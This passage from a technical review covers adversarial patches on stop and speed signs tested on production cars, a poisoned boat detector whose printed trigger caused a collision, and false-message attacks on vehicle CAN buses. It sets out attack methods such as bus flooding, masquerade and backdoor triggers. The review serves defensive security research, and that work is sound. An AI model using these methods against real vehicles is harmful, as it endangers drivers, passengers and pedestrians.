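Every car displayed the unaltered signs in every baseline run. Two of the 30 combinations worked, RP2 computed against Faster R-CNN and SIB computed against YOLOv5, and both hid the stop sign from C2 in all three runs. The other 28 never worked. Both attacks failed on C2 when computed against the other detector, and no attack hid the speed limit sign from C2.

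Transfer rates between research detectors poorly predicted these results. FTE had the highest published transfer rate and had reportedly fooled an unnamed production car, yet it failed on all four cars here. RP2 had the lowest rate and was one of the two attacks that worked, though with only two successes this could be chance. The drop from 51.6% to 6.67% is also partly due to how success was counted. The original papers counted individual camera frames, while the car tests counted whole approaches to a sign.

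### How long a car remembers a sign

While investigating the low success rate, Wang and colleagues found that some of the cars kept a sign in memory long after it had disappeared. They parked each car, showed it a roadside sign for one or three seconds, and then hid the sign. After waiting 20, 40 or 60 seconds, they drove past the sign's location. A car that had stored a speed limit would display it when passing that location, while one that had stored a stop sign would keep displaying it until the car had passed.

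C2, C3 and C4 kept the sign in memory in every run, even when it had been in view for only one second and they had then waited a minute. C1 never did, even after 20 seconds of viewing. The object trackers in driving software also keep objects in memory through gaps in detection, but typically for less than three seconds. C2, C3 and C4 appeared to store the sign's location and clear it only after passing that point, however long that took. The researchers call this spatial memorization. They did not test waits longer than a minute.

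Because of this memory, a patch that hides a stop sign for most of the approach still fails if the car recognises the sign for one second. A poster that imitates a sign, however, works if the car mistakes it for a real one just once.

A simple model shows how large the difference can be. Suppose there are $n$ decisive moments during the approach, each long enough for the car to remember what it detects. Let $p$ be the probability that the attack fools the detector at any one of them, and assume that the moments are independent. A hiding attack has to succeed at all of them, and an appearing attack at one or more:

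$$P_{\text{hide}} = p^n, \qquad P_{\text{appear}} = 1 - (1-p)^n$$

The table gives the results for ten decisive moments.

| Success at each moment, $p$ | Hiding attack succeeds | Appearing attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Almost never | 65% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| 90% | 35% | Almost always |
| 99% | 90% | Almost always |

Two attacks that each fool the detector half the time can therefore have nearly opposite effects on the car. Assuming that moments are independent exaggerates the contrast, because a patch that fools the detector at one moment will probably also fool it at the next, when the view has hardly changed. If the moments were perfectly correlated, both attacks would succeed with probability $p$. The real figures should lie between those for independence and perfect correlation.

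Conversely, a defence against hiding attacks only has to reveal the sign once during the approach, while a defence against false signs has to work every time. For attacks that make the car mistake one sign for another, the outcome depends on whether a later reading replaces the remembered one. If it does, an attack on a speed limit sign has to work close to the sign; otherwise it has to work where the car first reads the sign.

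### Scoring earlier attacks again

A patch rarely works equally well at every distance, so Wang and colleagues turned this reasoning into a score that uses separate measurements for each distance range. They divide the distance $d$ over which a detector can see the sign into $k$ equal segments. The frame-level success rate in segment $i$ is $f_i$ for a hiding attack and $g_i$ for an appearing attack. If the car travels at speed $v$ and needs time $t$ to remember a sign, there are $n = d/(vt)$ decisive moments, and the scores are

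$$\text{SysHA} = \prod_{i=1}^{k} f_i^{\,n/k}, \qquad \text{SysAA} = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{k} (1-g_i)^{n/k}$$

When the success rate is the same in every segment, these formulas reduce to the two simpler ones. The researchers illustrate the difference with an attack that never works in one half of the approach and always works in the other. Its average frame-level score is 50%, but the new score is 0% if the attack hides a sign and 100% if it creates one.

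They then printed stop signs for the three hiding attacks and measured them outdoors at up to 30 metres. The white-box tests used the detector each attack was designed for, and the transfer results are averages over six other detectors. The researchers averaged the new scores over speeds of 25, 30 and 35 mph and memory times from 0.05 to 1 second.

| Hiding attack | White-box: average over frames | White-box: SysHA | Transfer: average over frames | Transfer: SysHA |
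|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

Oddly, RP2 and FTE scored higher on the six other detectors than on the ones they were designed for. Averaging could explain this if one or two of the six were easy to fool at every distance and the rest were not. The car results had a similar pattern, with one car accounting for all the successes.

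The system-level scores reverse the frame-level ranking of SIB's two versions. The hiding version fooled more frames than the appearing version, about three times as many in the white-box test. But the appearing version scored higher at the system level, with 87.6% against 45.1% in the white-box test and 64.2% against 12.4% in transfer. Some improvements to appearing attacks also add little at the system level. A pattern with separate parts for long and short range raised RP2's frame-level success from below 70% to above 80%, but raised its system-level score only from 98.2% to 100%.

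These scores are estimates for a hypothetical car and depend heavily on the memory time, which nobody has measured below one second. For SIB's white-box results by distance, at a speed of 25 mph, the formula gives a score of about 66% if the car needs a full second to remember a sign, but about 1.5% if it needs a tenth of a second. The averages in the table combine such cases, so they are better evidence that frame-level scores are misleading than of how often a given car would miss a sign.

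### Whether the car stops in time

Before the production-car tests, *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) argued that a fooled detector need not make a car dangerous. It pointed out that detectors miss some ordinary stop signs and that signs are sometimes missing altogether, so designers of self-driving cars have to handle both anyway. This argument is weaker against an attacker who can choose the junction where a missing sign is most dangerous.

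In 2023 several of the same researchers tested the idea in simulation. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* covered the RP2, SIB and FTE attacks in five pairings with four detectors. The team printed full-size signs, filmed them from 45 metres down to 4 metres, and measured how often each detector missed the sign at each distance. They then simulated a car approaching a stop sign at 25, 30 or 35 mph and randomly dropped detections at those rates. The car's software also included a tracker, a planner and a controller.

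The attacks hid the sign from the detectors in 5.2% to 71.2% of frames, but the car stopped at the line in all ten runs at each speed for each pairing. The patches were least useful at the distances that mattered for braking. At 30 mph the car needed about 15 metres to stop, and between 15 and 20 metres one detector still found the sign in 90.4% of frames despite SIB's patch, so the car's tracker had already registered the sign by the time the car had to brake.

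The researchers then redesigned the patches around the car's approach. Earlier methods had trained on every apparent sign size equally often, but a car at constant speed sees a small, distant sign in far more frames than a large, near one. For a sign of width $L$ at distance $D$ and a camera of focal length $F$, the apparent size is $s = FL/D$. Since the car spends equal time on each metre of road, the share of frames at size $s$ is proportional to

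$$\left|\frac{dD}{ds}\right| = \frac{FL}{s^2}$$

The new method samples sizes in these proportions and trains only at distances where the sign is detectable and the car still has room to stop.

With both changes, the car failed to stop in about 70% of runs on average, up from zero. Against YOLOv5, the failure rate was 10% at 25 mph, 80% at 30 mph and 100% at 35 mph. The 25 mph result required a further adjustment to the pattern. A faster car has to start braking further away, where the sign looks smaller and is easier to hide. The original patches caused no violations because of how they were designed, so that result does not show that stop-sign attacks in general are harmless.

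The 2023 simulation and the production-car tests also define success differently. At 35 mph, the redesigned patch for YOLOv5 hid the sign in nearly every frame beyond 20 metres, roughly the car's braking distance, but in very few frames between 5 and 15 metres. The rooftop test would count this as a failed attack, because a production car's display would show the sign before the car passed it. An automated car relying on the same detection would recognise the sign too late to stop at the line. A test of automatic braking would therefore have to record when the car recognised the sign as well as whether it did.

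The original attacks were more dangerous to pedestrians. In the team's simulations of a car approaching a person in a T-shirt printed with an adversarial pattern, the car hit the person in about 47% of runs with the original pattern and 82% with a redesigned one. A memory for fixed locations would help less here, because a pedestrian can walk away from where the car first detected them.

### Two readings of the production-car tests

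In 84 of the 90 attack runs, the display showed the sign correctly. The tests used temporary signs that could not have been on any map, so the cars must have recognised them by camera. These results suggest that production cars may be harder to fool than research models, but do not prove it. An attacker who prints a published pattern and hopes it works on any passing car would probably fail.

It is less clear whether memory protected the cars. C1 resisted all six attacks without such memory, and the only car to miss a sign was C2, which has it. Since C2 can remember a stop sign after seeing it for one second, the two successful patches must have hidden the sign almost continuously during a slow approach. Wang and colleagues describe memory as one potential major factor and could not determine why C2 failed. They suggest its maker may use an older model or may have tuned it to avoid false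 alarms.

The results for C2 are more worrying than the 6.67% average, which is the success rate for an attacker who picks a patch and a car at random. Someone who wanted to hide stop signs from C2 could rent that model, try the six printed patterns in an afternoon and keep the two that worked, without knowing anything about the car's software. The researchers reported their findings to all four manufacturers.

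These results depend on the test conditions. The low speed probably made hiding the sign harder, because a slower car has more chances to recognise it. Suppose a patch succeeds in 90% of one-second windows and the car can see the sign from 30 metres. By the simple formula, the patch hides the sign for the whole approach 24% of the time at 5 mph and 75% of the time at 25 mph. Real driving adds vibration and motion blur, whose effects on the patches are unknown. The tests did not cover rain, dusk or night.

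Three runs per combination cannot rule out occasional successes or failures. Testing one car took more than two hours, and the researchers estimated that 30 runs per combination would take at least ten hours. The light would change too much in that time for a fair comparison. They estimated that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the cars with sign recognition sold in the United States in 2023. This figure is generous, because it counts all sales by five brands, including the one they did not test, and assumes that every model from a brand uses the same system.

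The attacks were also about two to six years old when the researchers published the results. The researchers left out the redesigned patches from 2023 because nobody had shown in physical tests that these transferred between detectors. Newer methods, such as the patch that Zhu and colleagues optimised against two detectors at once, may transfer better. But neither Zhu and colleagues nor Ji and colleagues, who developed the edge ring for signs, report a test on a production car.

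The rooftop tests included no appearing attacks, which make a car detect a false sign. The memory should make these attacks easier, so a false sign could still easily fool a car even if hiding a real sign from it is hard. The posters by Ma and colleagues, which they also tried on two production cars, are appearing attacks.

### Trials at sea

Researchers at the University of Plymouth have tested attacks on uncrewed vessels at sea. In *Adversarial AI Testcases for Maritime Autonomous Systems*, Walter, Barrett and colleagues (2023) found that several attacks worked on real vessels, but with different effects than in laboratory studies. Later that year, Walter and colleagues described red-team trials in more detail.

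The main platform was the uncrewed vessel *Bauza*. An operator ashore normally controls it over a satellite link. If the link fails, software takes over, using a version of the detector YOLOv8 trained on marine objects. The vessel continues its mission unless the detector finds an object in the camera image, in which case it stops and waits for the link to return. The team tested this software in Plymouth Sound, during a NATO exercise in Portugal and in a laboratory. The team kept manual control of the throttle on *Yellow Tin*, the smaller boat used in place of *Bauza* for the riskier trials.

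| Attack | How the team applied it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Changing one pixel or 50 pixels | Digitally, to the camera image | Limited success |
| Small changes across the whole image | Digitally, to the camera image | Confidence in a boat fell from 0.82 to below the detection threshold of 0.3 |
| Adversarial patch on a boat's wheelhouse | Digitally, to the camera image | A boat detected with confidence 0.57 went undetected |
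| Printed trigger for a poisoned model | Physically, at sea | The uncrewed boat hit the vessel displaying the trigger |

The collision is a system-level result on a real boat, but it was caused by a poisoning attack rather than an ordinary adversarial patch. In a poisoning attack, the attacker first alters the training data so that the model learns to respond to a chosen pattern. Here the model detected vessels normally until a multicoloured panel came into view, and then put the vessel in a class that the collision software ignored. An attacker would need to access the training data as well as print the panel. The team considered a patch one of the most likely attacks on *Bauza* because it needs no such access, but they did not report a physical trial of one. They also did not report the number of runs with the panel or its success rate.

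Some laboratory attacks were much less effective on the vessel. Changing a single pixel had worked in earlier research on small, low-resolution images, but *Bauza* has high-resolution cameras. Changes across the whole image did hide a boat, but an attacker would have to alter the camera feed as it arrived, at 60 frames a second. Anyone with that much access could probably take control of the vessel more easily in another way.

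Light affected the printed trigger most. The software detected it more consistently when the sun was behind the approaching boat. Bright panels worked at longer range than panels in marine camouflage colours, and panels of two metres by one worked at longer range than A4 sheets. Salt and water droplets on the camera housing weakened the attack but also made the detector worse at recognising vessels. In the wheelhouse example, light, rain and waves had already reduced the detector's confidence to 0.57, so the patch did not need to lower it as much. The team did not measure these effects separately.

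*Bauza*'s response to a lost link has an effect similar to that of a car's memory for signs. If a single detection makes the vessel stop and wait, an attack that hides an object has to work throughout the approach, while one that creates a false object has to work only once. An attacker may find it hard to steer such a boat into a ship but easy to strand it, and the team notes that a stopped vessel drifts with the wind and tide.

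In 2025 Walter and colleagues also tested the radar and AIS cross-checks described earlier against white-box patches that made the camera model detect nonexistent vessels. For comparison, they retrained the model with 197 patches added to its training data. The error in the confidence scores was 0.25 with no defence, 0.20 after retraining and 0.00 with the cross-checks. Retraining also slightly reduced the model's accuracy on ordinary images.

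The cross-checks did so well because the attack affected only the camera, so neither radar nor AIS confirmed the false vessel. When the researchers altered the images of the radar and AIS displays to create false contacts on both, the cross-checks reduced the error only from 0.50 to 0.32. Compressing the images as JPEG files reduced it further, to 0.20, but the results were much less consistent, and compression can erase small, distant boats.

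All of these tests used false objects. When a patch hides a real ship, the camera model reports no contact, so the checks have no confidence score to adjust and the system has to find the ship by radar or AIS. Walter and colleagues suggest that their method could also help in that case, but they did not test this.

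## False messages on the vehicle's internal network

An attacker who sends false messages on the vehicle's internal network doesn't need to deceive its sensors, but has to get into that network first. Testers usually assume the attacker already has access and measure how the vehicle responds to the messages.

### How control units share the bus

The control units on a CAN bus share one pair of wires, which can carry only one message at a time. Any unit may start sending when the bus is free. If two start at once, their message identifiers determine which one continues.

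Each unit sends its identifier one bit at a time and checks the wires as it does so. A 0 overrides a 1, so a unit that sends a 1 but reads a 0 has lost. It stops and tries again when the bus is free. Suppose a brake unit and an air-conditioning unit start together, with the invented identifiers 164 and 200:

| Sender | Identifier | The same number in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Brake unit | 164 | 0001 **0** 100100 |
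| Air-conditioning unit | 200 | 0001 **1** 001000 |

The first four bits match. At the fifth, the brake unit's 0 overrides the air-conditioning unit's 1, so the air-conditioning unit stops transmitting. The brake message goes through undamaged and without delay.

This rule lets urgent messages go first, but classic CAN doesn't stop a unit from using an identifier that isn't its own. A hijacked entertainment system could therefore flood the bus. *A Survey of Learning-Based Intrusion Detection Systems for In-Vehicle Network* (Althunayyan, Javed and Rana, 2025) describes an attack that repeats a message with identifier 0, which takes priority over all others, so that the other units can hardly send anything.

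### Fabrication, replay, suspension and masquerade

Researchers commonly sort attacks on the bus into fabrication, suspension and masquerade, as in *CAN We Trust Your Results?* (Koltai, Ács and Gazdag, 2026). Sundfeldt, Widstam and colleagues (2025) treat replay as a separate type in *Alleviating Attack Data Scarcity*. The types differ in what the receiving unit gets. In the table, a genuine unit sends its speed reading 100 times a second, and in fabrication and replay the attacker adds messages at the same rate.

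| Attack | What the receiving unit gets | Messages per second |
|---|---|---|
| None | Current readings | 100 |
| Fabrication | Current readings mixed with invented ones | 200 |
| Replay | Current readings mixed with genuine ones from earlier | 200 |
| Suspension | Nothing | 0 |
| Masquerade | Invented readings only, at the usual intervals | 100 |

A frequency check that raises an alarm when the rate falls outside 90 to 110 messages a second would catch fabrication but not masquerade, in which the attacker silences the genuine unit and sends messages in its place. It would also miss an attacker who adds only five messages a second. Genuine readings would then outnumber false ones by twenty to one, and the effect would depend on whether the receiving unit acts on each message or averages several.

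Liu, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Vehicular Intrusion Detection System for Controller Area Network*, found this blind spot in practice. They rebuilt detectors from 17 papers and tested them on traffic from a 2014 Toyota Corolla's electronics, set up on a bench. They created the masquerade by editing a recording, because silencing a real unit for long was difficult. One frequency-based detector found none of the false messages. Its accuracy was still high because only 9,331 of the recording's 466,121 messages were false, so a detector that never raised an alarm would have been right 98% of the time.

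### An attacker who is already inside

The best-known demonstration of how an attacker can get in took place in 2015, when the security researchers Miller and Valasek remotely interfered with a Jeep Cherokee travelling at 70 mph. According to Liu and colleagues, they exploited weaknesses in its entertainment system to reach functions including the steering and brakes. Althunayyan and colleagues note that some manufacturers put safety-critical units on a separate network, but that the networks still exchange data.

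Other attackers have connected directly to a car's wiring. The security researcher Ian Tabor found damage around the front bumper and headlight of his Toyota RAV4 that at first looked like vandalism. Thieves had reached the CAN wiring there and sent false messages that unlocked the car and started it without a key.

Some older cars were partly protected because they accepted electronic steering commands only at low speeds. *Low Cost, Open-Source Testbed to Enable Full-Sized Automated Vehicle Research* (2017) cites an attack that steered a 2010 Ford Escape through its parking assistant, but worked only below 5 mph. A self-driving car can't rely on such a limit because it has to accept steering commands at every speed.

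Tests that start with the attacker already on the internal network are useful because they show whether an autonomous vehicle detects contradictions. The Genoa team also started with this access when it inserted false ships on a vessel's navigation network. A human driver can feel the wheel turn unexpectedly, but driving software has to compare the planner's command, the message that reached the steering unit and the motion that the gyroscopes measure. If the planner's command was to go straight and the gyroscopes show a left turn, something is wrong, even if every message looks normal. The comparison fails if the gyroscope readings travel over the same bus and the attacker forges them too.

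The vehicle has little time to make this comparison. The car in the earlier drift test had $s = 0.8$ metres to spare on each side. If a false steering command gives it a sideways acceleration $a$, it reaches the lane line after

$$t = \sqrt{\frac{2s}{a}}$$

For a fairly gentle acceleration of 1 metre per second squared, this is about 1.3 seconds. If the safe response takes one second, as it did in that test, the car has 0.3 seconds to detect the attack. The slowest drift that reached the lane line in the test took eight seconds.

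### A test bench and artificial recordings

*FAV-NSS* (Li, Khandelwal and Shanker, 2025) describes a hardware-in-the-loop framework for testing network defences. A reprogrammable chip emulates four control units and the CAN bus between them. The units handle the engine and brakes, the airbags, the lights, and the sensors that detect braking and collisions. A separate computer injects attacks and records the traffic and the units' responses.

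The researchers first recorded how the units responded without an attack, then repeated the tests with one.

| Function | Normal response | Attack | Response under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision signal | The airbags fire and the engine control shuts off | Flood of messages | The airbags don't fire and the engine control stays on |
| Automatic lights | The lights follow the light sensor | Random messages | The lights come on without a signal from the sensor |
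| Brake signal | The brakes and brake lights come on | Forged messages | Braking stops and the brake lights stay off |

The bench shows both the false messages and what the brakes did, while a recording would show only the messages. However, the bench has no simulated car attached, so it can't show where a car would have ended up after its brakes released.

The team also used the bench to test an intrusion detector, a small neural network that examines four messages at a time. They replayed 180,000 messages from a public dataset, and the detector classified 99.98% correctly. It raised false alarms on 7 of 103,176 normal messages and misclassified 26 attack messages as normal. The detector took 5,056 microseconds to reach a result when it ran as an add-on to a control unit and 794 microseconds when it was built into the CAN controller.

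At 90 km/h a car travels 13 centimetres in the longer time and 2 in the shorter, so the time saved hardly affects how far the car strays. But the researchers calculate that four new messages can arrive every 1,184 microseconds on a busy bus of this speed, and the slower version of the detector would fall behind.

Developers also need recordings of attacks to train their detectors, but these are scarce because attacking a real vehicle is dangerous and expensive. Sundfeldt and colleagues, working with the Swedish truck maker Scania, therefore wrote a program that turns recordings of normal traffic into artificial attack recordings. It can add floods or random messages, repeat old messages, delete everything one unit sends, or replace that unit's data while keeping its identifiers and timing. To make the floods realistic, the team based their intensity on real attacks on three cars. False messages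 made up 38.6% of the traffic during an artificial flood, compared with 35.6% to 39.3% in the real ones.

Editing some messages in a recording leaves the rest unchanged. In a real truck, however, a false speed reading could change the braking, which would change many other messages. Sundfeldt and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot observe an attack's effect on the vehicle. Their masquerade attack also scrambles the genuine data at random, which is probably easier to detect than a plausible false value.

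The team trained two neural networks on 12 million messages from the artificial recordings, leaving out suspension. With sequences of 50 messages, one network raised false alarms on 0.09% of normal sequences and missed 0.2% of attacks. The other raised false alarms on 0.01% and missed 0.4%. Neighbouring sequences share 49 of their 50 messages, so if the researchers divided the data at random, the test set contained near-copies of the training data.

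### False alarms at real message rates

UN Regulation No. 155 asks carmakers to consider ways to detect false CAN messages, and a detector that they install has to work on a very large number of messages. In Scania's normal recordings, a message arrived every 0.0952 milliseconds on average, or about 10,500 a second. Each new message completes a new sequence for the detector to judge. With $n$ judgements a second and a false-alarm rate of $f$, the expected number of false alarms per second is

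$$A = nf$$

This gives about nine false alarms a second for the first Scania network and one a second for the other. Neighbouring sequences are so similar that the alarms would probably come in clusters, so there would be fewer separate incidents than alarms. On a bus carrying about 3,400 messages a second, the FAV-NSS detector would raise a false alarm roughly every four seconds.

To limit false alarms to one per 1,000 hours at Scania's message rate, a detector could misjudge only about one normal sequence in 38 billion. Scania's test set had fewer than two million sequences, far too few to measure such a rate. A practical system would have to combine many judgements before raising an alarm, which would leave the car less time to respond.

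The tolerable number of false alarms depends on how the car responds to them. Ben Othmane, Konapalli and Mareedu (2026), in *Extending Adaptive Cruise Control with Machine Learning Intrusion Detection Systems*, propose that a car on adaptive cruise control should make an emergency stop whenever the detector reports an intrusion. They prove that this can prevent collisions if the detector is accurate and fast enough. With any of the three detectors above and no further filtering, the car would brake hard every few seconds. Harmless irregular messages could also trigger a stop. Liu and colleagues point out that some units send messages only when something happens, and detectors that expect regular traffic can mistake these messages for an attack.

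### Detectors on unfamiliar cars

A detector that does well on one car may do badly on another. Koltai and colleagues tested five detection methods on seven public datasets, one of which contains identical attacks on an Opel Astra and a Renault Clio. They used the F1 score, which combines precision $P$, the share of alarms that are correct, with recall $R$, the share of attacks that the detector finds:

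$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

A method that looks for relationships between messages scored 30% on the Astra and 89% on the Clio. The attacks were the same, so the difference probably comes from the cars' normal network traffic. Another method, which checks the order of messages, scored 99.9% on a Volvo dataset that its inventors had published, but 23% on the Clio.

Scores also depended on the type of attack. When Koltai and colleagues compared three of the methods, the best score was 94% for floods, 51% for replay and 14% for suspension. The methods may have done so badly on suspension because it contains no false message to examine, although a simple count of messages would catch a unit that goes completely silent.

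High scores can also result from the makeup of the dataset. On recordings from a Kia Soul, one method had an F1 score of 80% but was no better than chance at telling attacks from normal traffic. The score may have been high because attacks were common. If two thirds of the time windows contain an attack, a detector that flags every window has a precision of two thirds and a recall of 100%, which gives an F1 score of 80%.

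Another widely used dataset, the one Li and colleagues replayed, combines attacks on a stationary car with normal traffic from a moving one, so a detector could do well on it partly by learning whether the car was moving. Koltai and colleagues also excluded a widely cited method because two columns of figures were swapped in its published results, a mistake its authors confirmed and which made the method look better than it was.

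Koltai and colleagues appear to have trained each method afresh on normal traffic from each dataset, so their results show how well a method works when retrained for a new car, but not how well a detector trained on one car model would work on another. Such a detector would probably do worse, because carmakers use different identifiers and their own, usually secret, data formats.

### Authentication, gateways and plausibility checks

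Message authentication doesn't need a model of normal traffic. The sender adds a code computed with a secret key, and the receiver rejects messages with a wrong code. This stops fabrication and masquerade by a device that lacks the key, and a counter in each message can stop replay. But on classic CAN, a three-byte code leaves only five of the eight bytes for data, and a forger has a one in 16.8 million chance of guessing it on each attempt. CAN FD, a newer version, has room for 64 bytes. Liu and colleagues add that ordinary control units may have only a few hundred kilobytes of memory, and that carmakers would find it hard to update older models.

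Authentication doesn't help when the attacker has taken over a unit that holds the key, because that unit can sign false messages. Authentication also can't restore the messages of a suspended unit. It can't prevent a flood of messages either, because the identifiers determine which message goes first before any receiver checks an authentication code. A flood can also interfere with an emergency stop if the brake command has to travel over the same bus.

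Gateways divide the network into parts and pass only permitted messages between them. Cassou-Mounat and colleagues include gateways with firewalls among the protections in their generic vehicle architecture. A gateway can block brake commands from the entertainment system, but it can't verify that a permitted message is true. An attacker can also bypass it by tapping the wires behind it, as the RAV4 thieves might have done in a car with a gateway. In some cars, no gateway separates the diagnostic port from the bus.

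Plausibility checks compare a message with the vehicle's physical limits or with readings from other sensors. A car cannot go from 50 to 90 km/h in a hundredth of a second, so a speed reading that makes that jump must be wrong, even if it carries a valid code. Subtler forgeries can pass these checks. *Model-Free Stealthy Attack on Vehicle Systems* (ud din and Ahmed, 2026) simulated a lane-keeping system in which false position readings moved the car 1.25 metres sideways, enough to leave its lane, while none of seven monitors raised an alarm more than 2.4% of the time. The simulated car had no second measurement of its lane position. A camera reporting to the monitor over a separate connection could have revealed the error, much as LD3 does for satellite spoofing.

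### From a false message to the car's motion

Very few published tests examine how a false message affects an automated car's motion. One is the lane-keeping simulation of a small electric vehicle at 20 km/h. The most extensive is by Zhou, Schmedding and colleagues (2022), in *Strategic Safety-Critical Attacks Against an Advanced Driver Assistance System*. They connected OpenPilot, the driver-assistance software from the road-patch tests, to the CARLA driving simulator and falsified the software's steering, accelerator and brake commands. A simulated driver took control 2.5 seconds after noticing anything unusual.

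In 83.4% of 1,440 runs with an attack, the car followed another vehicle too closely, stopped for no reason or left its lane. It crashed in 44.5% of the runs. When the attacks were timed at random, these shares fell to 39.8% and 22.9%. Runs without an attack had no such hazards or crashes, although the car still crossed a lane line about once every two seconds.

The surroundings affected the outcome as much as the attack did. False steering to the right caused a crash in all 240 runs, while false steering to the left caused only one. The car started near a guardrail on its right, on a road that curved left. Zhou and colleagues left out automatic emergency braking, intrusion detection and the safety checks in the device that connects OpenPilot to a real car, so their crash rates apply to a car without those protections.

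Ben Othmane and colleagues describe earlier simulations in which a car on adaptive cruise control received false readings of its own speed. The car consistently crashed when the false reading was 90 km/h but not when it was 60 km/h, so a tester who tried only the lower value would have passed the car.

Other recent work covers only part of this chain or studies a different network. *MDHP-Net* (2025) reports the software errors that resulted when a driver-assistance system was fed fabricated road video and false CAN messages. *Attack Injection to Vehicle Reactions* (Gaber, Wahid and colleagues, 2026) presents a closed-loop simulator for false messages sent between vehicles. In one recorded sequence, a vehicle reacted to a false message and then accurately reported its changed movement, which influenced another vehicle.

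The 2017 testbed showed that a device on the bus could control a full-size car's acceleration, but it did not show how automated driving software would respond. The Camry trial described earlier moved a real car, but with false lane data rather than forged CAN messages. FAV-NSS has control units and a bus but no car, and Zhou and colleagues simulated a car without using a physical bus. A team that connected FAV-NSS to such a simulation could inject a false brake message, record when the alarm came, and measure how far the simulated car travelled before it stopped.

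## What simulation can and cannot show about these attacks

Researchers simulate attacks mainly because trying them in real traffic is usually too risky (Feng, Ukkusuri and colleagues, 2025, *A Multi-Resolution Simulation Platform for Transportation System Security Testing and Evaluation*). A simulator also lets testers repeat a drive exactly, with and without the attack, and vary the attack as often as they like. In *ADAssure*, Roberts, Heidari Iman and colleagues ran each of three attacks 300 times against a simulated car overtaking another. They varied the size of a false position offset or the delay of the position messages, and some runs ended in a collision.

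Trials with real ships are expensive, and testers can't control the wind and waves well enough to repeat a trial, according to *Virtual Reality Fusion Testing-Based Autonomous Collision Avoidance of Ships in Open Water* (2024).

A simulator can miss real failures or produce failures that occur only in simulation. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), who surveyed 235 studies of the differences between simulation and reality in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, call the missed failures false confidence and the simulator-only failures false alarms. In a security test, false confidence is the more serious error because it leaves a weakness in vehicles on the road, while a false alarm wastes engineers' time.

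### From recordings to a real ship in virtual traffic

The simplest method is to replay recorded sensor data with a forgery added, as in the FusionRipper study. The recording contains real sensor noise but not the car's reaction to the attack. Simulating that reaction requires a closed-loop simulator. Software-in-the-loop testing runs the actual driving software in such a simulator, and hardware-in-the-loop testing adds real control units or receivers.

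For *In the Driver's Seat*, Song, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed one expert at each of nine companies about how the companies test automated driving. One expert explained that software simulation may be enough to check some functions but can't expose hardware failures or delays. The companies don't follow a fixed sequence from simulator to road, and often go back to simulation when the software changes.

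In vehicle-in-the-loop testing, a real vehicle moves through an empty area while its software receives simulated sensor data. Mixed-reality tests add virtual objects to what the real sensors record. At sea, the two methods are hard to tell apart, because a collision-avoidance system often gets its data on other ships as a list of radar tracks and AIS reports, and a tester can add a virtual ship to that list.

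In *Mixed Reality Testing for Maritime Vessels*, Piotrowski, Bokern and Steidel installed a market-ready steering system, whose internal workings they did not know, on a test vessel called *Sally*. A simulator on board followed the vessel's real position and sent the system radar tracks and AIS reports of a virtual ship approaching head-on. The simulator received the vessel's position about 0.27 seconds late, and its copy of the vessel was 0.34 metres from the true position on average, which is negligible at the distances between ships.

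The system did not follow COLREG. It turned away from the virtual ship, went back towards its route too soon and met the ship again. In one trial the virtual ship held its course, and *Sally* turned a full circle. In another the virtual ship also took evasive action, and *Sally* made two full circles. If the approaching ship had been real, the crew would probably have had to intervene before the second circle, so the trial would have revealed less.

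The name of a test type doesn't fully describe the setup. A hardware-in-the-loop test, for example, could combine a real brake controller with simulated camera images, or a real camera with a simulated car. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues therefore recorded whether each of six components was real or simulated: the surroundings, other road users, perception, localization, the vehicle's motion and the control computer. The same list would help readers of an attack study see which parts the attack tested.

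### What a simulator must reproduce for each attack

| Attack | What the simulator must reproduce | Usual shortcut | What the shortcut skips |
|---|---|---|---|
| False satellite signals | How signals travel and reflect, and how the receiver acquires, loses and regains them | Overwriting the position value | The receiver and all its checks |
| False AIS reports | Disagreement between AIS, radar and cameras, including missed echoes | Generating all sensor data from one list of ships | The contradictions that could expose a forgery |
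| Adversarial patches | Printed colours, light, lens blur, exposure and image processing | Pasting the pattern into the image | Everything that alters the pattern between the printer and the model |
| False CAN messages | Message timing, priority and error handling | Editing a recording, or changing a command in software | Delays on the bus and the reactions of control units |

Roberts and colleagues provide a rare comparison between the satellite shortcut and a real attack. In simulation, they moved the car's position by 20 centimetres to 1 metre. They also had data from a self-driving ride-hailing vehicle that lost its position during a real GPS spoofing incident near the port of a capital city. During the incident, the altitude and the position covariance (the receiver's estimate of its own uncertainty) also changed. The dataset has only 16 records, but it shows these two signs of spoofing,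 which overwriting the position would not produce.

The covariance the receiver reports with a spoofed position can also change the effect of the attack. Suppose a Kalman filter's position estimate has an uncertainty of 10 centimetres, and the filter receives a fix that is 20 centimetres off. If the receiver also reports an uncertainty of 10 centimetres, the estimate moves by 10 centimetres. If it reports 1 metre, the estimate moves by only 2 millimetres. A tester who changes the position but not the reported uncertainty may greatly overstate the effect of the attack. The test is realistic only if spoofing would leave the receiver's reported uncertainty unchanged.

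FORESEEN (2026), an Italian project on detecting attacks in convoys of cars, used another version of this shortcut. Its simulation added sine waves to the position, speed and acceleration that one car reported. A check for critically short distances between cars, calculated from GPS, raised an alarm in 92% of runs with a slow wave, none with a fast wave, and 1% without an attack. The simulation didn't test whether an attacker could make a receiver produce either wave.

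Feng and colleagues simplified the attack further so that they could study its effect on traffic. They replaced the FusionRipper attack and the position filter with curves fitted to 699 recorded attack trajectories. In the first stage, the simulated car wanders a few centimetres around its normal path. In the second, its sideways deviation after $x$ time steps is

$$f(x) = c\,a^{x} + b$$

where $a$, $b$ and $c$ depend on the driving situation. This is much faster than running complete driving software, and it can show how nearby drivers react to a car that leaves its lane. But the simulated car follows the curve whatever filter a real car might have, so the model can't show whether a better filter would stop the attack.

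A simulator has to make AIS and radar disagree in realistic ways even when there is no attack. A ship travelling at 10 knots moves about 50 metres between AIS reports, so its last reported position can be that far from its radar position. If a simulator places both at the same point, a cross-check with a tolerance of 10 metres will accept every genuine ship in simulation but reject many at sea. Piotrowski and colleagues recommend that simulated sensors include typical faults and delays. Their own simulator generated the radar tracks and AIS reports from the same virtual ship. To test spoofing, they would have to send the AIS reports without the radar tracks.

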